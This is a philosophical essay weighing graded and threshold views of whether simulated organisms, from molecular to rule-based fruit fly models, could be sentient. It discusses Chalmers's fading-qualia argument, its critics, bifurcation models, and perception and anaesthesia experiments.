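# Does sentience fade or switch on as a simulation gains detail? Graded and threshold views of the moral status of simulated organisms

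## What changes when a simulated animal is made less detailed?

A computer program can simulate an animal at many levels of detail, from its molecules or nerve cells to a few rules for feeding and fleeing. Many philosophers of mind think that a sufficiently detailed simulation could have experiences, including pain, but hardly anyone thinks the crudest programs could. Anyone who accepts both claims has to explain what happens in between. Experience might fade as detail is removed, stop at some point, or pass through a range where it is neither clearly present nor clearly absent. This matters in practice because people running a simulation that can suffer would have a reason to care how they treat it.

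Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain or relief. Conscious experience is broader. A system has it if there is something it is like to be that system, even when the experience is neutral, such as seeing a grey wall.

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, as a dog does. Its moral weight is how much its interests count against another being's in a decision. A being can have moral status but little moral weight. Rethink Priorities' *Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species* gives two possible reasons why a fly might have less moral weight than a dog. A fly's life may be unable to go as well or as badly as a dog's, or the same amount of suffering may matter less in a fly than in a dog. The philosopher Shelly Kagan's view allows the second possibility, but Peter Singer's does not.

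The fidelity of a simulation is how much of the original organism's structure, internal processes and behaviour it reproduces. Coarse-graining lowers fidelity by replacing many detailed parts of a model with fewer, simpler ones. On the graded view, experience, or the moral status it grounds, gradually diminishes as fidelity falls. On the threshold view, it is fully present above some level of fidelity and absent below it. Mixed views are also possible. For example, experience might switch on at a certain level of detail and grow richer above it.

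### Five models of one fly

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* makes a good test case, because neuroscientists have mapped its nervous system and several groups now simulate it. Imagine five models of the same fly:

- Model A follows the fly's molecules.
- Model B gives every neuron its branching shape and its ion channels, the pores that carry electrical current across the cell's membrane.
- Model C shrinks each neuron to a point but keeps the fly's own wiring.
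- Model D is a trained controller that moves a simulated body as a fly would and copies no part of a fly's brain.
- Model E is a few rules in an ecosystem program: approach food, avoid predators, breed when well fed.

Nobody has built model A or come close. The nearest work is on JCVI-Syn3A, a bacterium with only 452 protein-coding genes. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a molecular model of this cell with 7,193 proteins and 34,693 small molecules, built at about half the cell's real diameter to keep the computation manageable. Even that model is coarse-grained, meaning that it merges groups of atoms into single beads. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* draws on a different kind of whole-cell model, which follows a minimal bacterium through a 105-minute division cycle. A fly's brain has well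 over 100,000 neurons, each far larger than such a bacterium.

Parts of Model B have already been built. In *Distribution and voltage dependence of ion channels shape single-neuron computations*, Vieira, Deistler and colleagues (2026) simulated a single T5 cell, one of the neurons a fly uses to detect the direction of motion. With sodium channels concentrated in the axon, the cell's output fibre, the model cell fired in response to input. When they spread the same total sodium conductance evenly over the whole cell, it stopped firing. Increasing the conductance restored the spikes, but they were poorly timed and some were spurious. When they gave the model the channel positions and properties they had measured, it did not fire repeatedly, which agrees with recordings from real T5 cells. Instead, its sodium current sharpened the cell's preference for one direction of motion. A point neuron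 has no axon in which to concentrate channels, so the step from B to C loses, among other things, the effects of channel position.

*Morphology and synapse topography optimize linear encoding of synapse numbers in Drosophila* applies similar modelling to single neurons that carry signals from the fly's brain towards its body. No group appears to have modelled a whole fly brain this way. The closest attempt for a whole animal is BAAIWorm, a simulated worm in a simulated environment, which is discussed in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026). The simulation's brain component covers 136 of the worm's 302 neurons.

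*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes Model C, which has existed since October 2024. It is a running network of 127,400 neurons built from the fly's connectome, a map of its neurons and the synapses between them. Each neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit with one voltage, which drifts back towards a resting level of −52 millivolts. When a connected neuron fires, the voltage moves up or down in proportion to the number of synapses between the two. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the unit fires and resets. The group tuned only one number, the strength per synapse. Of the 164 predictions they could check against experiments, 91% held. The figure drops to 84% without one large screen, where a prediction of no effect was usually right because most cell types did not affect the behaviour under test. The model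 leaves out cell shape, direct electrical junctions between neurons, long-range chemical signals and internal states such as hunger, and its neurons stay silent until stimulated.

Larger maps have followed. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* reports a map of the fly's entire nervous system, published in *Nature* on 8 June 2026. In October 2026, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, applied the same neuron model, with the same settings, to a map of the brain and nerve cord together. Their network runs inside a simulated body and has 172,433 units, of which 6,404 are labelled as something other than neurons, mostly glia, the nervous system's support cells. Models of this size no longer need a large computer. Wang, Theilman and colleagues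 (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, fitted 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses onto 12 specialised chips, and *FPGAFly* (2026) reports 166,700 neurons on one chip.

Model D comes from *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* (Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues, April 2025). The group built a body with 102 degrees of freedom from microscope images of a female fly. They then trained artificial neural networks to move it, rewarding them for matching recordings of real flies, including about 64 minutes of walking. The networks turn steering commands into leg and wing movements, as the nerve cord does in a real fly, but the group does not present them as exact models of the nerve cord. Ecologists and hobbyists have written programs like model E for decades, and a short one fits on a page.

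Real projects can fit more than one of these categories. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a point-neuron brain like model C that steers a body through trained walking controllers like those of model D. A few neurons link the brain to the controllers, and the engineers set by hand how strongly each one affects turning or speed.

### Why the five models do not form one scale

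A model can lose structure, internal dynamics or behaviour separately, so ranking the models from A down to E doesn't show which of these each one lacks.

| Model | Structure | Internal dynamics | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, molecules | everything, down to the molecule | in principle all of it | in principle all of it, given a body and surroundings |
| B, branching neurons | wiring, cell shape, ion channels | voltages within each cell | untested for a whole fly |
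| C, point neurons | wiring | spikes, in places at the wrong rates | feeding and grooming signals; finding odours, once in a body |
| D, trained controller | the body only | none of the fly's | walking and flight, closely matched |
| E, a few rules | none | none | rough outcomes, such as eating and fleeing |

The trained controller walks more like a fly than the point-neuron brain of Shiu and colleagues does, although the controller contains nothing of the fly's brain. The point-neuron brain has no body, so its only behaviour is the firing of neurons that would move a body.

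In the model by Minnick and colleagues, a simulated fly's behaviour was much more lifelike than the activity inside its network. The fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources in walled arenas. When they shuffled the wiring, keeping the number and type of each neuron's connections, the share fell to 18%, so the fly's actual wiring clearly contributes. However, the network supplies only how attractive the odour is, and a hand-written rule works out which side it is on. An odour set off 68% of the network's Kenyon cells, neurons that the fly uses to learn smells, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly. Once started, about as many kept firing without any odour.

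When the group tested the network outside the body, weakening one class of synapse to 15% of its strength brought the response to an odour into a realistic range. In a simple arena, however, all 20 simulated flies walked to the odour source with or without this correction. The corrected and uncorrected flies behaved differently only when the group added learning. After a punishment signal delivered without any odour, the uncorrected flies avoided the source, while the corrected flies still walked to it.

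Neuroscientists who try to copy brains now treat fidelity in much the same way. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) rate existing brain models on ten dimensions and find that none scores highly on all of them. They call a model an "emulation" only if it reproduces the original's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. A "simulation" matches the original's outputs but need not reproduce those dynamics. (Philosophers commonly use "simulation" more broadly, to cover both.) They consider it an unresolved empirical question which biological details a faithful copy needs, and they do not address consciousness.

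A simulation can become less detailed in different ways, and a theory of sentience has to specify which losses matter. If experience depends on functional organisation (the pattern of causal relations among a system's inputs, internal states and outputs), then the trained controller probably ranks well below the point-neuron brain, however gracefully it walks. Someone who goes by behaviour would rank the controller higher. A threshold, if there is one, could be the loss of one particular feature that a crude model might happen to keep and a more detailed one might lack, so it need not be a point on the line from A to E.

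### Four things that "partly sentient" can mean

Suppose someone says that the point-neuron fly is partly sentient. That could mean any of the following.

- Its experience is fainter or poorer than the real fly's, as a toothache is duller after a painkiller, or a garden has less colour at dusk.
- It has a smaller quantity of the same experience. The feeling is no weaker but there is less of it, as when one child in a class has a headache instead of two.
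- It is a borderline case: "sentient" neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, like "bald" for a man whose hair is thinning.
- It either is or is not sentient, and nobody knows which. The light in a closed refrigerator is like this for someone who suspects that the switch is broken.

Quantity is the hardest of these to picture for a single simulation. Tomasik's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* recounts a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a brain made of conducting wires is split while it is running. An insulator slides lengthwise down the middle of every wire, leaving two circuits side by side that do the same computation. Bostrom thinks something important has happened, though many people disagree because the brain would not notice. If there are now two experiences instead of one, the amount of experience has doubled without any feeling becoming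 more intense.

On the graded view, experience must become fainter, poorer or smaller in quantity as a simulation loses detail. The threshold view does not require any of these changes. Its defenders can say that every simulation is either sentient or not, and that calling one "partly sentient" only reflects human ignorance. Borderline cases of sentience would be a problem for a sharp threshold, and whether there can be any depends partly on what vagueness is.

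Confusing the probability that a simulation feels pain with the strength of that pain leads to mistakes about what it is owed. A one-in-ten chance that a simulated fly feels pain in full differs from certainty that it feels pain a tenth as strong. The two cases can have the same expected moral weight, which is the average of the moral weights a being would have under rival hypotheses, weighted by the probability of each. But more research could help only in the first case, by settling whether the fly feels pain, because in the second the strength of its pain is already known. Numerical estimates of moral weight, for insects or simulations, need to be read with this difference in mind, since the same number can describe either case.

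### The assumption about model A

The comparison of the five models assumes, for argument's sake, that model A, the molecular simulation, would have whatever sentience the real fly has, if any (whether flies are sentient is disputed). On this assumption, any difference in the less detailed models comes from the loss of detail.

Tomasik considers a program that stores the position of every proton, neutron and electron in a person's body as a long list of numbers and updates the list step by step. He finds it somewhat hard to believe that such a list could be a mind. He is inclined to accept it because real physics also consists of simple updates to tiny particles, and a mind is visible only at a larger scale. He also thinks that the structure of the computation is what matters, and cites in support David Chalmers's thought experiment in which chips replace a person's neurons one at a time.

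Mark Bishop, whose paper "Why Computers Can't Feel Pain" Tomasik criticises, would reject the assumption. He objects that, under a suitable interpretation, all sorts of physical systems carry out the same computation as any given computer. If the computation were enough for pain, there would be pain in places where nobody believes it exists. Tomasik replies that those other systems might also produce conscious minds, though he concedes that this does not fully answer the worry.

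John Searle would reject it for a different reason. He held that brains produce consciousness through their biological causal powers, and that simulating those powers does not reproduce them, just as a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the physical causal structure of a system. Its defenders therefore hold that an ordinary computer has almost no consciousness whatever it simulates, although a machine with circuits physically arranged like a brain might have more. If any of these critics is right, all five flies have equally little consciousness, if any, when run on an ordinary computer, because the important loss occurs in the step from the living fly to the machine, before any coarse-graining begins.

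## Does the fading-qualia argument show that experience survives coarse-graining?

Critics such as Searle think that consciousness depends on what a brain is made of. The best-known argument against them is the philosopher David Chalmers's fading-qualia argument. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the ache of a headache.) For most losses of detail, this argument doesn't show that a simulation keeps its experience, because it is about swapping parts for others that do exactly the same job, and a coarser model usually does a different job.

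Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends a principle of organisational invariance, which states that if a system has conscious experiences, any other system with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, has experiences of exactly the same kind. A description of a system's functional organisation lists its components, the states each one can be in, and the rules by which those states and any inputs determine what happens next. It omits what the components are made of, so a brain and a set of silicon chips could share one organisation. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share a functional organisation and are in matching states at the time. The states must match because a sleeping twin does not share a waking twin's experiences.

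Chalmers means this principle as a claim about the laws of nature in the actual world. He grants that an isomorph with no experience is imaginable and perhaps involves no contradiction. He argues that denying the principle has consequences that are hard to believe, but he doesn't claim to have proved it.

### From a person to Robot

If the principle is false, there could be a silicon copy of Chalmers that works exactly as he does but feels nothing. He calls this copy Robot and imagines a series of small changes that would turn him into it. Surgeons replace one neuron with a chip that takes in the signals the neuron would have received, computes what the neuron would have done, and passes on the same signals. Then they replace a neighbouring neuron and let the two chips communicate digitally. They continue until no neurons remain, and replace the glial cells too if those turn out to matter.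 The person behaves as before at every stage, because each remaining neuron still receives the signals it would have received without the replacements.

*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes a version closer to simulation, in which tiny devices in the brain relay signals to and from a program that simulates the missing neurons. Functionalists, who tie consciousness to functional organisation, must say that consciousness persists throughout. The paper argues that Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, who defend integrated information theory, must say that consciousness gradually fades.

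In Chalmers's example, the person is at a basketball game, sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears a roaring crowd and has a throbbing headache. Robot, at the far end of the series, is at the same game and experiences nothing. Between the two, the experience must either vanish at a single step or fade over many.

If it vanished at a single step, one neuron made the difference between a vivid basketball game and nothing at all. Surgeons could switch back and forth between that neuron and its chip, turning a whole field of experience on and off. By replacing the neuron piece by piece, they could narrow the difference down to a few molecules. Chalmers objects that any such point would be arbitrary, and that the jump would be unlike anything in the known fundamental laws of nature. (Some philosophers defend a jump by pointing to nonlinear systems, which can change abruptly.)

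If the experience faded, there would be someone about halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe. Joe sees washed-out pink where the original person saw bright red, hears the crowd as a distant rumble, and feels the headache as the mildest twinge. Yet he still exclaims about the vivid uniforms and may even complain about the noise. If beliefs depend on how a brain functions, he believes what he is saying, so he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing, even though he is attentive and reasons as well as the original person. Chalmers finds this very implausible, because in every familiar case a rational person who pays attention can judge their own experience reasonably well. He concludes that Joe's experience hasn't faded at all, and that Robot is conscious too.

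Some real people are badly wrong about their own experience, such as patients who have gone blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that something has damaged the way these patients form beliefs, whereas Joe shows no sign of confusion. He also denies that his reasoning is like the argument that proceeds one grain at a time to the conclusion that a single grain of sand is a heap, which depends on ignoring the vague cases in the middle. Chalmers allows that there could be a continuum between being conscious and not being conscious, but he objects to what life in the middle of it would be like.

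### Searle's trapped patient

John Searle imagined the middle of the series differently. As the chips go in, the patient realises that he is going blind. When the doctors hold up a red object, he wants to cry out that he can't see anything. Instead he hears his own voice, out of his control, reporting a red object. He knows what is happening but can't tell anyone, so he is not mistaken about his experience.

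Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could amount to this horrified realisation. The remaining neurons are doing just what they did when he was enjoying the game, and the chips are doing what the missing neurons would have done. A new belief such as "I can't see anything" need not show in behaviour, but it must make some difference to how the brain works, and here there is no difference. Searle's patient is possible only if thoughts can change while the brain works as before. That would require a strong form of dualism, the view that the mind is something beyond the physical brain. This seems a good answer for anyone who rejects dualism about thought.

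Searle also suggested that the chips might gradually paralyse the patient or impair him in some other way. Chalmers replies that such chips would have failed to copy the brain's organisation, so his principle would not apply. For the same reason, it does not apply to the many simulations that also fail to copy that organisation.

### How fine is fine enough?

A brain can be described at many levels, from two hemispheres down to billions of neurons. Chalmers requires a level fine enough to fix the system's behavioural dispositions, meaning what it would do in any situation. He thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough, and adds that "a coarser level might also work". Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that replacing parts larger than neurons might also preserve all of a person's behavioural capacities. If so, those replacements would keep the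 organisation that matters by Chalmers's definition.

The fading-qualia argument does cover some coarse-graining. Suppose surgeons replace a clump of a hundred neurons in Joe's brain with one chip that always sends the rest of the brain the same signals the clump would have sent. The chip's internal workings may be much simpler than the clump's. The rest of Joe's brain still works as before, so if his experience had faded, he would wrongly believe that it hadn't.

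The argument gets weaker as the replaced parts get larger. It relies on Joe being rational. If one chip replaces all the regions he reasons with, and only its outputs match theirs, it is no longer obvious that any reasoning is going on. In the extreme case, a single device replaces the whole brain and produces the right behaviour by any means, perhaps by looking up each response in an enormous table. Chalmers's definition of functional organisation requires more than matching inputs and outputs, but he does not work out how far a model can simplify the inner workings before experience is at risk.

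### Replacement and coarse-graining

The series from Chalmers to Robot changes the material and keeps the functioning fixed, whereas the five fly models could all run on the same computer and differ in what they compute.

The step from a living fly to model A, the molecular simulation, is the closest to a replacement. A version of model B would also qualify if each simulated neuron responded to its inputs exactly as the real one does. Both models are programs, not networks of chips, but Chalmers deals with a similar case. He replaces the neurons with tiny people, then reduces their number until one person does all the work, keeping a written record of every neuron's state. He thinks that the experience survives if the causal organisation is preserved among the marks on paper. A computer that updates a long list of stored numbers does much the same work as that person.

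The step from B to C is different, because point neurons lose the effects of channel position. A programmer could try to add one of these effects by hand, such as the T5 cell's sharper preference for one direction of motion. If the result matched the real cell's output in every situation, the coarser model would have lost nothing that affects the rest of the brain. The existing point-neuron brain has no such additions. It also lacks hunger, so it cannot respond differently during starvation, as a real fly would. It is therefore not a functional isomorph of a fly, however well it predicts experiments.

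Matching behaviour on a particular test does not make two systems isomorphs either. Someone who saw Minnick and colleagues' corrected and uncorrected flies only in the simple arena might have thought them equivalent and missed the difference that appeared with learning. The trained controller, model D, is a more extreme case. It walks in a lifelike way but has no disposition to feed or to learn about smells.

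Chalmers does not expect experience to survive changes of this kind. He says that it fades when someone falls asleep, and along the chain of animals leading back from people to trilobites. A dog's experience of colour is poorer than a person's, and a dog is also worse at telling colours apart. These cases are not paradoxical, because functioning and experience decline together. A drowsy person, for example, does not insist on being wide awake. Going from a detailed fly to a few rules is much more like going from people to trilobites than like turning Chalmers into Robot. Joe's case therefore gives no reason to think that a fly's experience would survive the loss of detail, or that it would disappear.

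Chalmers's companion argument, "dancing qualia", illustrates the difference. Surgeons install a silicon copy of part of someone's visual system, with a switch that hands control from the neurons to the copy and back. If the copy produced blue experiences where the neurons produced red ones, flipping the switch back and forth would change the colour the person experienced when looking at an apple, without their noticing. In the 1990s Chalmers found this even harder to believe than Joe's case, though according to Mogensen he now considers the fading argument the stronger of the two. Now suppose the surgeons install a cruder circuit that sends different signals to the rest of the brain. When they flip the switch, the person may well say that the apple looks odd, and that would not be puzzling.

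His objection to sudden disappearance applies better to coarse-graining, since a jump from full experience to none would seem arbitrary whether or not functioning stayed the same. But the objection is still weaker here than for replacement, because a small change to a model can greatly change what the model does, as moving the sodium channels did in the simulated T5 cell. If some loss of detail had a similar effect on a whole brain, a sudden loss of experience would at least coincide with a sudden change in how the brain worked.

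Exact replacement may also be impossible. Mogensen notes that Chalmers's principle is compatible with the hypothesis, for which he cites Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, that nothing without neurons and glia could have exactly the same functional organisation as a conscious brain. If that is right, the principle could still be true, but it would not apply to any computer simulation, because every simulation would lose some of that organisation.

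### A fly has no opinion about its experience

The fading-qualia argument has a problem with flies even when the replacement is perfect and no detail has been lost. If replacing half of a fly's neurons with perfect chips caused any experience it had to fade, it would be hard to say what the fly was wrong about. It makes no claims about how vivid its colours are, and there is no evidence that flies have beliefs about their own experience. Chalmers limits his premise to conscious beings with "the appropriate conceptual sophistication", which a fly presumably lacks. The fly's experience could therefore fade without the massive error that made Joe so implausible.

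A defender of the argument can reply that Chalmers states the principle for any conscious system and offers the human case as evidence for a general law. It would be strange if silicon could support a person's headache but not whatever a fly feels. Chalmers similarly says it would be arbitrary to accept the principle for every system except those whose parts are technically impossible to replace one by one.

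The reply works well enough against the idea that silicon is the wrong material, but it helps less in deciding how detailed a simulated fly has to be. A person's behavioural dispositions include everything the person would say about their experience, so a copy that preserves all of them also preserves these reports. A fly's dispositions are fewer and simpler, and a fairly coarse model might reproduce them all. The model might then meet Chalmers's condition, since its organisation would be detailed enough to determine its behaviour. But someone could still hold that a fly's pain depends on finer detail, such as what happens inside its neurons, without having to accept that anyone like Joe could exist.

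Appealing to the fly's behaviour instead of its beliefs might repair the argument, but the new version would rely on a mismatch much less odd than Joe's. If the fly's pain had faded to a twinge, it would still flee from heat as vigorously as ever. That seems odd, but people pull their hands away from a hot stove before they feel any pain, so vigorous avoidance already occurs without strong pain in ordinary life.

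### Is anything wrong with Joe?

Some philosophers reject the argument even for people. In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), Ned Block disputes the claim that nothing is wrong with Joe. As Mogensen reports the objection, the processes Joe uses to examine his own experience misfire completely, and it is natural to call that a pathology. Chalmers replies that these processes work as well as the original person's, because Joe and that person are functionally identical. Block thinks this begs the question by assuming that nothing can be wrong with Joe unless something is wrong with his functioning. Mogensen agrees that the premise about introspection needs a firmer basis. He adds that something bizarre is clearly going on in Joe's case, and that he wouldn't be surprised if someone repaired the argument.

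Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, says the argument is meant to convince people who suspect that silicon can't be conscious. These people don't trust Robot's reports of vivid red experiences. If they did, they wouldn't need the argument. They should be just as wary of the same reports from a system with one real neuron left. Yet the argument requires them to trust what Joe, further back in the series, says about his experience. They could extend their trust in ordinary people forwards along the series, or their distrust of Robot backwards, and Schwitzgebel sees no good reason to prefer one to the other.

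Schwitzgebel also explains why Joe's mistake would be unsurprising. Suppose, to simplify, that introspection works by one part of the brain sending queries to the other parts to check what is being experienced. If chips replaced the visual areas and the experience of red disappeared, the queries would still get the old answer, because the chips copy the neurons' outputs exactly. Schwitzgebel compares this to looking at a red tree through a device that turns its light green. Even someone with excellent eyesight would call the tree green. He still supports Chalmers's conclusion, but for a different reason. He argues that many intelligent species, built in very different ways, probably exist in the universe, and that humans would have to be remarkably lucky to be among the few made of the right material.

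The best reply to this objection may be one that Alex Popescu made in a comment on Schwitzgebel's 2022 post, an earlier version with the same title. Popescu reads Chalmers as addressing people like Searle, who think that a belief about an experience partly consists of the experience itself. They already accept that Joe has some experience, so they should accept that he can genuinely introspect. Chalmers then only needs to show that Joe could not form new beliefs about the fading while his brain works as before. But Popescu thinks that Chalmers's opponents can answer this argument. Someone who believes that experience is not physical should say the same about thought, which would make Searle's trapped patient possible. Schwitzgebel largely agreed, and said that Chalmers's account of such judgements had always seemed to him the weak point in the view.

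Other responses don't depend on Joe's introspection going wrong. Mogensen responds that it may be indeterminate whether Joe is conscious at all, and Bostrom proposes that Joe has a smaller quantity of the same undimmed experience.

The blog post *fading qualia* raises a more basic doubt about the evidence for Chalmers's premise that no rational being in good working order could be massively wrong about its experience. Even if people are reliable judges of their own experience, everyone tested so far was made of ordinary human tissue. Their reliability is therefore equally consistent with the narrower claim that no such being made of human tissue could be massively wrong. Replacing someone's neurons would not show an observer which claim is true, because the patient would report no change either way.

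Chalmers's premise still has some support, because rejecting it makes it hard to trust anyone's judgement about their own experience. If a being that functions perfectly could be wrong about its experience merely because of what it is made of, people need some reason to think they aren't wrong about theirs. Evolution can't provide one, because a creature that judges its experience correctly leaves no more offspring than a functionally identical creature that gets it wrong. Chalmers makes a related point about the brain's molecules, which change all the time while its functions stay the same. If such changes could alter experience without anyone noticing, everyone's experience might be changing now.

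*fading qualia* treats this worry as a practical reason to accept the premise when developing a theory of consciousness, because any such theory has to start from what people know about their own experience. But this doesn't make the premise more likely to be true. The post compares it to an assumption that chemists must make to have any hope of developing a drug, which is no reason to take the drug untested. It therefore advises against relying on the premise to decide whether to upload one's mind to a computer or how to treat intelligent AI systems. The same caution applies to the treatment of a simulated fly, even one that copies every neuron perfectly.

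## Could experience switch off at a threshold?

If a threshold view is right, somewhere between the molecular simulation of the fly and the one built from a few rules, losing one more detail ends experience altogether. That seems to require the kind of arbitrary jump in nature that Chalmers objected to in the fading-qualia argument.

One reply is that many ordinary things change abruptly when their causes change smoothly. For example, a strut under a slowly growing load shows little change until it buckles.

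### A model in which vividness collapses

Sebastián and Martínez (2024) develop this reply in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*. A tiny change in conditions can abruptly change where a system settles, by removing the state it had settled in. Mathematicians call this a bifurcation. Philosophers often assume that an abrupt change can result only from an abrupt cause. For a system that obeys continuous equations, the assumption holds for its changes from one instant to the next, but not for where it settles, which is what people usually want to know.

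Their example is an imagined law for H, the vividness of a person's experience:

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

The left side is the rate at which vividness changes over time, and L stands for the number of active neurons in the brain. (L has to go below zero for the example to work, so it can't be a plain count. It must be something like the number of neurons above or below a reference level.)

Vividness settles where the right side equals zero. One such state is H = 0, no experience at all. Any others must satisfy H⁴ − H² − L = 0, which gives

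H² = (1 ± √(1 + 4L)) / 2

The plus sign gives a stable state, to which vividness returns after a small disturbance. The minus sign gives a state only when L is between −1/4 and 0, and that state is unstable, so a small disturbance moves vividness away from it. At L = −1/4 the square root is zero and the two states merge, at an H of about 0.71. When L is below −1/4, neither state exists, and vividness can settle only at zero.

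A vividness of zero is also stable whenever L is negative. So when L is between −1/4 and 0, vividness has two stable values, and its history determines which one it takes.

| L | Settled vividness as neurons are lost | Settled vividness as neurons return |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.75 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| −0.1 | 0.94 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 0.85 | 0 |
| −0.24 | 0.77 | 0 |
| −0.26 | 0 | 0 |

As neurons drop out, vividness falls gradually from 1.41 to 0.71, then drops suddenly to zero at L = −1/4. If the neurons come back, vividness stays at zero until L reaches 0, where the slightest disturbance raises it to 1. This dependence on the direction of change is called hysteresis.

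If a similar law governed simulated animals, with L as a measure of detail, the same program could have experience or lack it depending on its past. A programmer could gradually simplify a running fly simulation to L = −0.1 and leave the fly's experience largely intact. If a colleague started the same simplified program from a blank state, the simulated fly would have no experience.

### How sudden is the collapse?

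Chalmers anticipated this kind of reply in a footnote. He says that a small change in a nonlinear system can have a large effect, but the dependence is still continuous. There will therefore be intermediate cases with intermediate values, so experience would still fade. He adds that no combination of continuous laws can produce a real discontinuity.

Mogensen makes a similar objection to the equation itself. H passes through every value between 0.71 and zero as it falls, and whether the fall counts as fast or slow depends on further assumptions. Working through the equation supports him. H takes about 30 units of time to fall past 0.71 if L stops at −0.26, and about 300 if L stops at −0.2501, but the equation doesn't specify whether a unit is a millisecond or a year. H also approaches zero without reaching it, so if any positive value means some experience, the person in the model never entirely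 loses experience.

Sebastián and Martínez can fairly answer that vividness never settles between 0 and 0.71, so nobody could spend years at 0.3. That rules out the faintest versions of Joe, Chalmers's half-replaced man, but not all of them. A Joe who starts at 1.41 and settles at 0.85 has lost a good part of his vividness and still says that nothing has changed.

Mogensen also objects that nothing shows that vividness obeys this equation, which is harder to answer. Sebastián and Martínez say only that no one should assume it doesn't. Neuroscientists do use bifurcations to model the loss of consciousness. *Whole-brain models to explore altered states of consciousness from the bottom up* (2020) describes simulated brains that show complex activity near a bifurcation. Far from the bifurcation, they lack sustained, complex responses to a disturbance, as sleeping and anaesthetised brains do.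 The paper also discusses a type of bifurcation in which two equilibria collide and vanish, as they do here at L = −1/4. These models make it plausible that brains contain switches of this kind. But they describe brain activity and modellers have to tune them finely, so they don't show that vividness follows the same curve.

Mogensen also considers a version in which experience depends on whether some variable is at a stable state. Unlike vividness, stability arguably isn't a magnitude, so it could vanish at a point without breaking Chalmers's rule about continuous laws. But Mogensen can't see what the variable would be, since replacing neurons with perfect chips leaves the brain's functional organisation unchanged.

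That doubt is weaker for coarse-graining, which does change the organisation. A simplified brain might be unable to sustain a pattern of activity that a more detailed one can. If experience required that pattern, it would end at a definite level of detail. The model's equations would determine that level, so the cut-off would be neither unexplained nor arbitrary. It is hard to say which pattern matters, though, because self-sustaining activity is easy to produce. It arose even in Minnick and colleagues' model, where the Kenyon cells wrongly kept firing.

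Mogensen has his own defence of sudden disappearance. If someone writes a sentence about bright yellow socks over and over, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until the sentence can no longer be read. Experience might likewise keep its full content while whatever carries that content degrades, then vanish after one more small loss. The analogy makes a sudden end easier to understand, but it gives no reason to expect one in any particular simulation.

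### Do people see brief images all at once or by degrees?

Some evidence about how experience starts and stops in people comes from experiments on the attentional blink, in which people watching a rapid stream of items often miss a target that comes soon after another one. Sergent and Dehaene (2004), in *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?*, asked participants to rate the visibility of such target words on a continuous scale. The ratings were almost all-or-none. Participants either identified a word as well as they did outside the blink or didn't detect it at all.

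*Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness* reports a similar pattern for digits followed shortly by a second image, called a mask. Visibility ratings rose above a quarter of the scale in 0.3% of trials with no digit and in 97.4% of trials with the longest delay before the mask. At intermediate delays, ratings clustered near the two ends of the scale, and most digits went from unseen to seen as the delay grew from 33 to 66 milliseconds.

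Other experiments found many middle ratings. *Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence* notes that Sergent and Dehaene found them when they masked words instead of using the blink. Nieuwenhuis and de Kleijn (2010), in *Consciousness of targets during the attentional blink*, then found them during the blink itself. The choice of scale may matter. According to *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, the scale in the early studies had 21 positions and labels only at the ends, which may have drawn people towards the ends. Later researchers often used four labelled steps, including "brief glimpse" and "almost clear experience".

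Results from studies that rely on performance also conflict. *The Attentional Blink Reveals the Probabilistic Nature of Discrete Conscious Perception* found that the delay between two targets affected how often people perceived the later one but not how precisely they represented it, as would be expected if perception switches on or off. *Perceptual Awareness Occurs Along a Graded Continuum* tested 112 adults on four tasks, including the attentional blink, and found that a model with a single continuum accounted for all the results.

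The graded and threshold views could both be partly right. *The Emergence of Visual Awareness* describes a view on which people gain access separately to a word's simple features, its letters and its meaning. Even if each kind of access switches on abruptly, the overall change could look gradual. Similarly, experience might seem to fade gradually in a simulation that abruptly lost one capacity after another.

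Better ratings may not settle whether awareness is graded or all-or-none. *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images* argues that current methods can't distinguish graded awareness from all-or-none awareness of something graded. A person who reports a "brief glimpse" might be partly aware of a picture or fully aware of a faint one. The evidence so far doesn't establish that awareness is all-or-none in people, let alone in simulated flies.

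### Flies go under and come round at different doses

Hysteresis is easier to find. In *A Conserved Behavioral State Barrier Impedes Transitions between Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness and Wakefulness*, Friedman, Sun and colleagues (2010) gave mice and fruit flies slowly rising and then falling concentrations of an anaesthetic gas. They counted a mouse as anaesthetised when it could no longer right itself, and a fly when it stopped moving for at least five minutes. The table gives the concentration at the midpoint of each response curve.

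| Animal and gas | Going under | Coming round |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse, halothane | 0.77% | 0.27% |
| Mouse, isoflurane | 0.90% | 0.83% |
| Fly, halothane | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Fly, isoflurane | 0.43% | 0.29% |

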